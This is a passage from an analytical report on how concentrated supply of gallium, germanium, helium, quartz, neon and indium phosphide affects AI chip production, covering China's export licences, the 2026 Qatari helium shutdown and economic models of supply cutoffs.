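| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
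| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | not measured |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at every stage. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite. It has 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. Gallium and silicon have no reserve figures, because gallium has no deposits of its own and quartz, the source of silicon, is common. Most of the concentration therefore comes from where companies and governments built their plants, and others could build plants elsewhere. Cobalt is a partial exception, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half of the reserves and mines 73% of world output.

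Rebuilding can be slow, however, because a new mine often takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production. Replacing a mined material with a manufactured one can even increase dependence on the same country. China makes 91 to 94% of battery-grade synthetic graphite, compared with 78% of mined graphite, partly because the process needs cheap electricity.

Refining remains concentrated. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* (2025) found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. The 2026 edition found that concentration in refining rose slightly for most minerals in 2025. Projects announced outside China would provide more capacity for mining than for refining. For rare earths, the IEA expects these projects to provide nearly 50,000 tons of mining capacity by 2035, but less than 40,000 tons of refining capacity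 and only about 18,000 tons for metals, alloys and magnets.

### The gallium that refineries throw away

Gallium should be one of the easier materials to produce elsewhere, because a refinery that already processes bauxite or zinc ore needs only extra recovery equipment. Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues (2016) estimated in *On the current and future availability of gallium* that refiners could recover at least five times as much gallium from these ores as the world then produced, and that coal could add at least another 1.3 times world production. They concluded that the main limit was "installed production capacity", and that any short-term shortage would not have geological causes.

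*Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher*, a release from the German research center HZDR, gives Frenzel's estimate of potential gallium production as 2,900 to 10,400 tons a year, or 7 to 25 times actual production at the time. The estimate for germanium is 1,200 to 4,300 tons a year.

Those multiples are out of date. They imply world gallium production of a little over 400 tons a year, but production was about 900 tons in 2025, so the same range is now about 3 to 12 times output. Akimitsu applies the older factor of five to current production, but the potential supply behind that factor is now only a little more than twice current production, unless growth in bauxite and zinc processing has also raised the potential supply.

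Some of this gallium passes through Chinese refineries, so buyers could not get it during a Chinese cutoff. Akimitsu puts the West's share of alumina refining at about a third. The lowest estimate is 2,900 tons, and a third of that is nearly 1,000 tons, enough to match world production. This calculation is rough, because ores differ in gallium content and the estimate also includes zinc.

Private companies have not recovered this gallium because the market is small and the investment is risky. Compound Semiconductor, a trade magazine, warns that in markets this small, a new producer could create a surplus and push down the price it was counting on. It cites indium, whose price tumbled after the 2015 collapse of the Fanya Metal Exchange, a Chinese trading platform that had been a large buyer. Chinese gallium producers also have about 700 tons of unused annual capacity, equal to more than three-quarters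 of world output, and could use it to undercut a new competitor. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Akimitsu attributes all three exits to cheaper Chinese metal.

A new producer also needs a reliable source of raw material and committed buyers before it can borrow money to build. Its Chinese competitors have spent two decades learning to lower their costs. If the new producer succeeds, much of the benefit goes to chip and defense companies, which gain a second supplier without paying the producer for that security. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price.

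The IEA reports that gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China. High prices outside China should attract new producers, but the gap is largely due to Chinese export controls. Investors have to consider that China could relax those controls and bring the price down before a new plant has paid for itself.

### What losing gallium and germanium would cost the United States

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) models what would happen if China stopped all its net exports of the two metals for a year. It first estimates the new price and quantity in the rest of the world, using stocks, spare capacity and how strongly producers and buyers respond to price. Without China's net exports, which were 159 tons in 2022, the rest of the world would have 39.5% less gallium. The team estimated that a 1% price rise reduces demand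 by about 0.53%. At that rate, the price would have to rise to about 2.6 times its original level to bring demand down to the remaining supply. Germanium supply would fall by only 5.5%, because other countries produce more of it and inventories could replace up to 58% of China's net exports.

The second step uses input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. The model limits the industries that use gallium to the metal still available, then finds the pattern of production closest to normal. The estimated loss in American gross domestic product (GDP) is $3.1 billion for gallium (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion), or about 0.013% of GDP, and $0.4 billion for germanium (range $0.01 billion to $1.1 billion). Losing both at once would cost $3.4 billion.

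Higher prices account for 6.1% of the gallium loss, and reduced production accounts for the rest. This fits the cost-share argument but only weakly confirms it, because the model assumes that an industry needs a fixed amount of gallium for each dollar of output that uses it.

*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 84 materials and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, one country stops supplying the United States for a year, and other countries are not allowed to pass its material on. Losing China's supply would cost the American economy $1.42 billion for gallium and $0.81 billion for germanium. Higher prices account for only $116 million and $29 million of those losses. Version 2.0, published in April 2026, added appendixes on data and methods but left the main estimates unchanged.

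The gallium estimate is less than half the 2024 figure, while the germanium estimate has doubled. The two models use data from different years and simulate different cutoffs. The newer model also separates the companies in each industry that use the metal from those that do not, which probably reduces the knock-on losses. Because the estimates are so sensitive to the setup, they are useful only as rough orders of magnitude.

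Both models also assume that the United States loses the same proportion of its supply as the rest of the world outside China, so American chipmakers cannot outbid foreign buyers in the models, though they might in practice. The models cover only one year, and Nassar told Metal Tech News (2024) that developing new sources or substitutes often "takes far longer".

For AI, the greater problem is that these models measure only American output. By Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, so much of the damage from a shortage would occur outside the American economy. Helium, for example, ranks 81st of the 84 materials, with an average effect close to zero, because American helium producers would gain about as much from higher prices as American buyers would lose. That ranking can mislead because it doesn't reflect whether a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea could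 still get helium.

### How much power does concentration give a supplier?

The IEA's 2026 risk ranking, which also accounts for alternatives and strategic uses, puts yttrium, graphite, tellurium and cobalt in the same high-risk group as gallium, germanium, tungsten and magnet rare earths. Nassar and colleagues measure something different but also rank gallium and germanium high, at sixth and seventh of 84.

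An input's high place in either ranking does not establish that controlling it gives power over AI. The HHI for high-bandwidth memory is less than half that for gallium, but losing the memory would stop AI chip production much sooner. Most current AI processors are designed around this memory, while a data center can replace gallium nitride power converters with silicon ones.

Stocks let buyers keep producing for a while when supply is interrupted. Schnebele estimates that American gallium consumers held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and used 19,000 during the year, so they had about nine weeks' supply. The estimate excludes finished wafers and any government stockpile. Nine weeks' supply could cover a delayed shipment, but not a year-long ban.

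Whether a material can be replaced depends on its use. Silicon amplifiers compete with gallium arsenide ones in some mid-range phones, but Schnebele finds no effective replacement in many defense applications. Silicon-germanium can replace gallium arsenide in some transistors, but China dominates germanium as well as gallium. Manufacturers often use less of a material in each product before they replace it entirely. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling prices would cut the use of heavy rare earths in some magnets by about 43%. Complete substitution can also spread within a few years, as when cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10% of the electric vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025.

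The cost to the supplier also matters, and for gallium it is low. China's net exports in 2022 were worth about $69 million, valued as metal at that year's average American import price. According to USGS's 2024 model, withholding them would cost the United States alone about 45 times as much. China can therefore afford to lose these sales for a long time.

The effect of a long cutoff would depend on how quickly others can build new capacity. This can be fast, as it was for tellurium, another by-product in the IEA's high-risk group. The United States imported over 95% of its tellurium in 2021. A large copper operation in Utah then installed equipment to recover it, and by 2023 the country was a net exporter, though it still did not refine the recovered material itself. Nassar and colleagues recommended removing tellurium from the list of critical minerals because of this change, but they warn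 that the risk could return if either of the two domestic producers stopped recovering it.

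## What happened when wars and storms cut supply of helium, quartz and neon

Models of a year-long cutoff depend on assumptions about stocks, prices and substitutes that are hard to check until supply fails. Supplies of materials that chipmakers use have failed three times since 2022. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped about half of the world's output of chip-grade neon. In 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the North Carolina mines that supply most of the purest quartz. In 2026, the US-Israeli war on Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply. No major chipmaker appears to have lost significant output in any of these cases, although commentators warned each time that chip production was at risk.

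| | Neon, 2022 | Quartz, 2024 | Helium, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply lost | About half of chip-grade output | Most of the purest grade | About 30% of all helium |
| Duration | Open-ended | About two weeks at the larger producer | Nine months so far, with a partial restart |
| Spot price | Rose several times over | Little visible change | Doubled within weeks, tripled by October |
| Main defenses | Stocks, Chinese supply | Stocks | Outbidding, contracts, stored gas |

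### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

Neon makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print most layers of a chip. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both had stopped by March 2022, and Russia captured Mariupol that May. Spot prices rose to several times their earlier level, yet world chip sales reached a record that year. Chipmakers had stocks, and laser makers had cut their machines' gas use after prices spiked in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Chinese plants also sold more neon.

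Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that the 2022 shortage led South Korea to look for more suppliers and to produce such gases at home. But South Korea still bought 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan's chipmakers became more dependent on Qatar, which supplied nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% in 2021, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

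### Spruce Pine and Hurricane Helene

A quartz crucible for chip-grade silicon usually lasts only one crystal because it cracks as it cools, so crystal growers need a steady supply. The crucible's inner layer, which touches the melt, needs the purest quartz, and most of that comes from around the town of Spruce Pine. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine it there. Neither publishes detailed output figures, so estimates of their combined share of the purest grade range from about 70% to 90%.

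Hurricane Helene brought about two feet of rain to Spruce Pine in late September 2024. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp both stopped work on September 26, before the worst of the storm. The storm then washed out roads and a railway line and cut off power. Sibelco found only minor damage to its plants and restarted production about two weeks later, while The Quartz Corp took somewhat longer.

Losing 80% of world supply for two weeks removes about 3% of a year's output. The Quartz Corp had kept safety stocks at several sites since a fire at one of its refineries in 2008, and crucible makers and crystal growers also held stocks. It takes months to get from quartz sand to a crucible, then a crystal, a wafer and a finished chip, so a short gap in mining can be made up before it affects chip output. Solar manufacturers also needed fewer crucibles at the time because they were cutting production after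 a glut.

Chip sales rose 25.6% in 2025 to $791 billion, according to DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026). This growth makes a serious loss of wafers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because sales depend on prices as well as output.

A year-long closure would be much harder to manage. Crucible makers can already use less pure quartz from other countries for the outer layer. For the inner layer, some use synthetic silica made from purified silicon compounds. It can be purer than natural quartz but costs more. The Chinese deposits announced in April 2025 are a possible third source, although their quartz has tested less pure than Spruce Pine's. They would also be little help to buyers that China chooses not to supply, and China has already delayed quartz shipments to Taiwan.

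### The helium shutdown and the warnings

Qatar extracts helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas. In 2025, Qatar produced about 63 million cubic meters of helium, a third of the world's 190 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The state company QatarEnergy halted production on March 2, 2026, after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, so Qatar could not ship what it had already produced.

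More strikes on March 18 and 19 caused damage that QatarEnergy expected to take years to repair. The company said the damage would reduce its annual helium exports by 14%, equal to only 4 to 5% of world supply. The rest of the loss came from the shutdown and the closed strait.

Many of the warnings gave chip factories only weeks. The "two-week clock" in the Tom's Hardware headline came from the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, who was talking about distributors. He said that if the outage lasted longer than about two weeks, distributors might have to move their equipment and requalify suppliers, which could take months. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, quoted him on March 21 as expecting the real shortage in a few weeks, when the last containers filled before the war would have reached Asia.

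These estimates had a sound physical basis, because liquid helium slowly warms and escapes as gas, so a shipping container can hold it for only 35 to 48 days. About 200 containers, each costing around $1 million, were stuck in the Middle East, and there were few spares elsewhere. One consultant told the *New York Times* that a chipmaker could store about six weeks' supply. Others thought that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had enough for several months.

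Some forecasters were less worried. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted that chipmakers would outbid other industries for helium and avoid severe disruption. Kornbluth expected suppliers to put chipmakers and hospitals first.

### Why chip factories kept running

The calmer forecast was right. In late June, almost four months into the shutdown, Petroni and Orru found that the feared crunch had not happened. Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two large European chipmakers, said their production had not suffered, and TSMC expected no significant impact.

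This evidence is mostly company statements and the view of a Moody's analyst, not production figures. Companies like to reassure investors, so small losses may have gone unreported. But a long stoppage at TSMC would have been hard to hide, because its customers would have been waiting for their chips.

Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium. When the world lost Qatar's 30%, the remaining 70% was 2.8 times what they needed. American and European sanctions ban Russian helium, so some buyers couldn't use all of that supply. But Russia and Algeria together produce only about 15% of the world total, so even without both countries the remainder would have been 2.2 times chipmakers' normal use.

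Chipmakers could also afford the higher prices. At a quarter of world output, the chip industry would use about 47 million cubic meters of helium a year, or 1.7 billion cubic feet. *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), an October article from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), gave the market price as $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Even at $1,200, a year's helium for the entire industry would cost about $2 billion, or 0.25% of its 2025 sales. Few other helium buyers could absorb that price as easily.

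When the spot price of helium doubled in March, most chipmakers did not have to pay it, because they buy under long-term contracts. Kornbluth told Chan that the spot market normally accounts for only about 2% of helium sales. Contract prices followed more slowly. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

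Contracts with the big gas companies also gave chipmakers access to helium stored underground. In 2025, Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet. If full, it could supply the chip industry for about 21 months. Air Products drew on its own cavern in Beaumont to serve customers who had lost Qatari supply. The Moody's analyst, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, told Petroni and Orru that existing caverns held more than the chip industry uses in a year.

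The six-week estimate covered only a chipmaker's own storage. As long as gas companies could refill those tanks from elsewhere, they had six weeks to reroute deliveries, and they did so in time. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of these gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

The Cailian Press article reports that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began, but the increase may be hard to sustain. The United States exported 38 million cubic meters in 2025, so a 70% increase would add about 27 million a year, or more than two-fifths of what Qatar produced. But McDermott and St. John (2026), in *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, reported that American extraction plants are at their limits and that new ones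 take years to permit and build. The extra helium must therefore have come mostly from storage or from other American users. If all of it came from storage, and the caverns held enough to supply the chip industry for one year, they would be empty in less than two years.

### Who went short instead

The order in which suppliers ration helium gives a rough idea of who lost out. Healthcare uses 25 to 30% of the world's helium, mostly to cool MRI magnets. Supplying chipmakers and hospitals in full would take 50 to 55% of normal world output, leaving 15 to 20% for everyone else, who normally use 45 to 50%. Without stored gas, welders, laboratories, balloon sellers and other users would have had to cut their consumption by 60 to 67%. Stored gas made the actual cuts smaller, but it is unclear by how much.

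Some chipmakers were safer than others. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, buys helium from three suppliers and that one of them had restricted its allocations. Polar's president said that 40 to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium and that all production would stop without it. European buyers were rushing to secure supplies in October, according to Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026).

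AI chips would probably be among the last products affected. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics suggested that a shortage could lead chipmakers to favor them over less profitable consumer products. Data centers also depend on helium for storage, because most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more are filled with it to reduce drag on the spinning disks. Western Digital, a major drive maker that gets 89% of its hard drive revenue from cloud companies, had already sold out for 2026 before the shutdown. A cut in its helium supply could have affected AI operators even while chip factories ran normally.

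### How Chinese chipmakers fared

*Beyond export controls*, an analysis by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, warned that small Chinese factories making older types of chips could run out of helium within weeks. China imported well over 85% of its helium, more than half of that from Qatar, and had no state reserve. Leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might last up to six months, but Chinese factories were not known to hold large stocks, and few had invested in equipment to recover used helium.

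Trivium China reported that China's spot price for helium at 99.9999% purity had risen 110% since the end of February, and that most suppliers had stopped quoting spot prices to serve their contract customers. But there is little sign that Chinese factories closed, although stoppages at small private ones might not have received much attention. Russia had supplied 40% of China's helium imports in 2025, and Chinese buyers could purchase Russian helium that American and European companies could not. Russia limited this advantage in April by imposing temporary export controls of its own.

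The Chinese government's actions indicate that supply was tight. In June, China moved to create a helium reserve, and on July 10 it temporarily banned helium exports. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought China was protecting its own chipmakers more than pursuing a political aim, and he expected a limited effect on the rest of the world because China exports little helium (ABC News, *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026). In August, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) reported that China was still speeding up its efforts to secure supplies.

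### What has happened since June

In June, the shortage seemed close to ending. Iran and the United States were negotiating a peace agreement, and Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month* cited a source who said Ras Laffan could be running at its remaining capacity within a month. But the war escalated again in July. Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reported that in late September QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said the company was still producing very little LNG. He expected normal gas operations to resume within weeks of the strait reopening.

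*Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge* (Sergie, 2026) counted at least 20 LNG shipments through the strait between early September and October 20, roughly what Qatar shipped in a week before the war. Cailian Press reported that helium production had also partly resumed. The recovery was too small to relieve the helium market. Helium spot prices had tripled since the start of the war, as CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) reported in October, though they remained below an earlier peak of more than $2,000 per thousand cubic feet.

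The US Department of Energy named helium a critical material on October 23, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The federal government had finished selling its own helium reserve two years earlier, so the stored helium used during this shortage was mostly private. In November, Marketplace reported that Qatar's helium, 30% of world supply, was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the outlet that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

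For now, the strait matters far more than the damaged LNG production lines at Ras Laffan, but repairing the lines will take much longer than reopening the strait. On December 5, al-Kaabi said that the two lines, which accounted for about 17% of Qatar's LNG, should return between mid and late 2029. Varghese (2026), in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*, also reported that the first line of a large expansion should start in the first half of 2027. It could eventually replace some of the lost helium if QatarEnergy extracts helium from the additional gas.

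### How a deliberate cutoff would differ

In all three cases, the remaining suppliers were mostly free to sell to whoever paid most. Nobody was trying to keep neon, quartz or helium from a particular chipmaker. A government that wanted to cut off a chipmaker would have to stop other countries from filling the gap and traders from reselling what it sold to other buyers.

Helium shows how broad such an effort would need to be. The United States produces 43% of the world's supply and Qatar about 33%. If both withheld all their helium, the remaining 24% would almost cover the quarter of world supply that chipmakers use. Chipmakers outside the two countries could also draw on stocks for a time and prioritize AI chips. A smaller group of suppliers could still hurt a buyer with few alternatives, particularly one that sanctions or export bans had already shut out of part of the market.

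Outbidding other users also works only when they have enough of the same grade to give up. Chipmakers could take much more helium from other industries because they normally use only a quarter of the supply. If Spruce Pine closed for a year, they could outbid solar manufacturers for the remaining high-purity quartz, but there might not be enough of it for the inner layers of all their crucibles. They would then depend more on their stocks than on outbidding others.

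A war can also cut several inputs at once. South Korea began monitoring 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment for which it relies heavily on the Middle East. One was bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits. South Korea gets 90% of its bromine imports from Israel, another party to the war. Backup helium supplies are also concentrated, with Wyoming alone producing about 20% of the world's helium. If an accident had stopped production there during the Qatari shutdown, only about half of world output would have remained. That is still twice what chipmakers use, but suppliers would have had to choose between many more hospitals, laboratories and factories.

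## What China's export licences did to gallium, germanium and indium phosphide

China has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since 2023 and of indium phosphide since 2025. For almost a year, it also banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. Prices outside China rose sharply, and one large wafer maker's indium phosphide sales fell by 60% before its first licences arrived. AI chip production does not appear to have fallen in any of these cases.

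### How an export licence works

China's Ministry of Commerce requires a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The exporter has to name the customer and state what the final user will do with the material, as Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* explains. The ministry can approve the application, reject it or keep reviewing it. A long review can hurt the buyer almost as much as a refusal, so the government can restrict supply without announcing a ban.

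Because every application names a buyer, the ministry can hold up one company's orders while approving the same material for others. It also learns which foreign companies depend on which materials.

Export permits are slow to obtain even when China approves them. AXT, a California company that makes semiconductor wafers in China, needs a permit for every customer order, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). The wait is about 60 business days, or 12 weeks, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance, after China export licenses granted* (2025). Some exporters may face less paperwork, because the ministry also issues general licences that last up to three years.

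China requires a licence only for exports, so a factory in China can buy the same material without one. Once a shipment has left the country, the ministry has little control over it beyond the buyer's promises and the threat of refusing the next order.

### Gallium and germanium since 2023

The licensing rule took effect on August 1, 2023. Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium products that month, compared with about 5 tons of gallium products and 8 tons of germanium products in July, when foreign buyers were stocking up. Exports resumed as China granted the first licences, but customs recorded no shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. Recorded shipments to the United States had therefore already stopped when China announced its ban that December.

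In November 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, to January 27, 2027, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Exporters still need licences during the suspension, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

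The extension is also shorter than the 12 weeks that AXT's permits have typically taken. If gallium applications take as long, an American company that applied on the first day might not get an answer before the suspension ended. Such a company would be safer holding large stocks or buying from a supplier outside China than relying on the suspension.

Prices rose, but the size of the effect depends on which prices are compared. American importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram for gallium in 2025, about a third more than in 2022. USGS had estimated that a complete stop in Chinese exports would raise the price by about 160%. The actual controls were looser, because China kept licensing sales to other countries, and some importers probably had contracts at older prices. The IEA's comparison shows a much larger effect, with gallium costing about five times as much in Europe as in China.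 Germanium averaged about $4,100 per kilogram in 2025, more than twice its price before licensing began.

Traders can also profit from a fivefold price gap by getting metal out of China. Levi Parker, head of the American trading company Gallant Metals, told Reuters in July 2025 that he was getting about 200 kilograms of Chinese gallium a month. He said that agents bought it in China and that a shipping company sent it through another Asian country, labeled as iron, zinc or art supplies. At that rate, he would supply about an eighth of the gallium that American companies use in a year. His account is hard to verify, but such a small quantity would be easy to hide.

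Trade data give stronger evidence of indirect shipments for antimony, a metal covered by the same ban. The United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly three years before that. Both countries had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony, although neither was among the top ten in 2023. This strongly suggests that Chinese antimony was reaching American buyers indirectly. Gallium and germanium probably took similar routes, but the antimony figures don't measure how much of either reached the United States.

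Some of the indirect trade is lawful. Tom's Hardware notes that the United States gets most of its germanium from Belgium and Canada, and that Belgium imports germanium from China. A refiner that buys Chinese metal under licence and turns it into another product can weaken a ban without smuggling, unless China makes the refiner promise not to sell to Americans.

No AI chipmaker appears to have lost output because of China's export controls. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI processors, said in July 2023 that it expected no direct impact. These processors contain at most traces of gallium or germanium, so the controls are a weak test of whether a ban can stop AI chip production.

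Companies that sell germanium itself were affected more. AXT's revenue from germanium wafers fell from $2.9 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $272,000 two years later, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Licensing probably explains part of the drop, although demand may also have fallen. Satellite makers use these wafers for solar cells, so the decline is weak evidence of any effect on AI.

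### Indium phosphide

Indium phosphide (InP) has a much more direct use in AI hardware, because the lasers in many data center links need it. On February 4, 2025, China began requiring export licences for InP, for two indium compounds that laser makers use to grow crystal layers, and for the related production technology. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on the industry, divides production into three steps. Smelters recover raw indium, refiners purify it to at least 99.9999%, and wafer makers combine it with phosphorus and grow crystals.

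China is strongest in the first step, where it produces more than half of the world's raw indium, and weakest in the last. Japanese companies dominate the highest grades of purified metal, made almost entirely from Chinese indium. Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals of Japan, together with AXT, supply more than 90% of the wafers. The 2025 rule left out ordinary indium metal, so the Japanese companies could still get their raw material. Sumitomo said that the controls had not affected its production, according to a June 2026 Reuters investigation, *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*.

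AXT was exposed to the export controls because it had moved its InP production to China, close to the supply of indium. Its wafers need a Chinese permit even when the buyer is American. In June 2025, AXT said it had obtained its first permits, which covered only some customers (*AXT Subsidiary Receives Export Permits for Indium Phosphide*, 2025). The permit requirement affected its quarterly results.

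| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | $9.1 million | Last quarter before the controls |
| Q1 2025 | $3.8 million | Controls began in February |
| Q2 2025 | $3.6 million | First permits arrived in June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1 million | More customers received permits |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 million | Fewer permits than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6 million | Slightly more permits than expected |
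| Q2 2026 | $30.7 million | Chinese sales more than doubled |
| Q3 2026 | $54.3 million | Demand exceeded production capacity |

In the first half of 2025, AXT sold $7.4 million of InP, about 59% less than it would have at its late-2024 pace. Third-quarter sales made up some of the loss, leaving InP revenue for the first nine months about 25% below that pace, so many of the missing sales were only delayed. In the fourth quarter, AXT's total revenue was $23 million, below its forecast of $27 million to $30 million, mainly because it again received too few export permits.

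AXT's revenue is an imperfect measure of supply. By late 2026, the company was charging more and selling larger, more valuable wafers, so the number of wafers must have grown more slowly than revenue. The drop in early 2025 is easier to interpret, because sales fell when the controls began and recovered as soon as permits arrived.

The controls also changed where AXT sold its wafers. North America's share of AXT's total revenue fell from 10% in late 2024 to 1% a year later, and was still 1% in early 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, China accounted for more than half of the company's revenue, although AXT estimated that Chinese buyers made up about 30% of world demand for InP.

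These figures overstate how far American data centers lost access. A Chinese company can buy a wafer without a permit, make lasers from it and put them in a transceiver, the module that converts electrical signals to light and back. The module can go to an American data center. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, attributed the company's growth in China partly to the country's role in making AI equipment for the world market. The controls therefore push some laser production into China.

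### From a permit shortage to a capacity shortage

Coherent, an American maker of lasers and transceivers that gets most of its InP wafers from AXT, warned of a shortage in early May 2026. That month AXT called export permits its most significant challenge, though it had just sold more InP in a quarter than in any quarter of the previous year. Supply from AXT had recovered from the first shock, but AI companies now wanted far more lasers.

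China approved another batch of exports in late May. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reported that the optical industry expected only limited relief. In August, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) again found a severe shortage, even though China had eased some controls, and attributed the shortage to demand from data centers moving to faster optical links.

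Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reported in November that by the third quarter AXT was rationing its output among all its customers, including those in China. Its own production capacity was now limiting its sales. If export licences were still the main cause of the shortage, Chinese customers, who don't need them, should have been able to get all the wafers they wanted.

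In early 2025, AXT probably had spare capacity, so a missing permit meant that it sold fewer wafers. In late 2026, it could sell the same wafers to a customer in China, so a refusal now mostly changes who gets them. That may still matter a great deal to Coherent.

The shortage is likely to last into 2027. AXT's order backlog grew from over $100 million to more than $500 million in the third quarter, although the new total includes multi-year agreements. CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026), a Chinese financial report, put typical delivery times at over nine months. It also reported that AXT had most of the permits it needed for the fourth quarter, when the company expected total revenue of about $90 million.

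The price increase reflects both the controls and the boom in demand. Reuters reported that a six-inch InP wafer cost $5,000 by June 2026, 250% more than before the controls, which implies an earlier price of about $1,430. Laser makers can easily pay the higher price if they can get the wafers. A six-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimeters. Even if each laser took up a whole square millimeter, a generous allowance, and half of them failed, the wafer would cost about 57 cents per working laser. The transceivers that contain these lasers sell for hundreds of dollars or more.

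### Did the shortage delay data centers?

Most of the reported delays were in the laser supply chain. Konrad Wang, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that delays in AXT's permits had disrupted wafer supplies to VPEC and LandMark, two Taiwanese companies that make optical components. He also said that Lumentum, Coherent's main American rival, was sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output. Both statements are evidence of a tight market, but Wang did not identify a data center that opened late.

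Wang went further and described InP as one of several bottlenecks that together limit data center construction. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in July that his company and Coherent could not meet demand from Nvidia and other customers. These statements make it plausible that some data centers have received their optical links late or used fewer of them. But a laser company has a reason to talk about scarcity, since customers who fear a shortage will sign long contracts.

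Coherent's results show little sign of lost output. In Coherent's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive, Jim Anderson, said that the company made about 80% more InP lasers in the June quarter than a year earlier. Its data center revenue that quarter, when Coherent gave its warning, was up 66% from a year earlier and 24% from the previous quarter. In the following quarter, its combined data center and communications revenue was 79% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Coherent Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026).

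At most, the wafer shortage made Coherent, which was already growing very quickly, grow more slowly than it would have with more wafers. That is far less than the predicted disruption of data center construction around the world.

The largest estimate of the shortage is the least reliable. Zhou cites industry estimates that buyers would want the equivalent of 2.6 to 3 million two-inch wafers in 2026, while manufacturers could produce only about 750,000, leaving more than 70% of demand unmet. The same estimates put the gap at about 70% in 2025, yet laser production kept rising rapidly. The demand figure probably includes duplicate orders that customers placed with several suppliers, or purchases they would like to make but have not planned around.

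The capacity figure also looks doubtful. Zhou reports that one Chinese producer, Xinyao Semiconductor, can make about 150,000 wafers a year, which would be a fifth of the world total if they are two-inch wafers. But Zhou also puts the combined share of all Chinese producers other than AXT's subsidiary at less than 10%. Xinyao may have a lot of unused or unproven capacity, or its figure may measure something else. Either way, the 70% gap is too uncertain to use as an estimate of lost AI hardware.

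### Where the new wafers will come from

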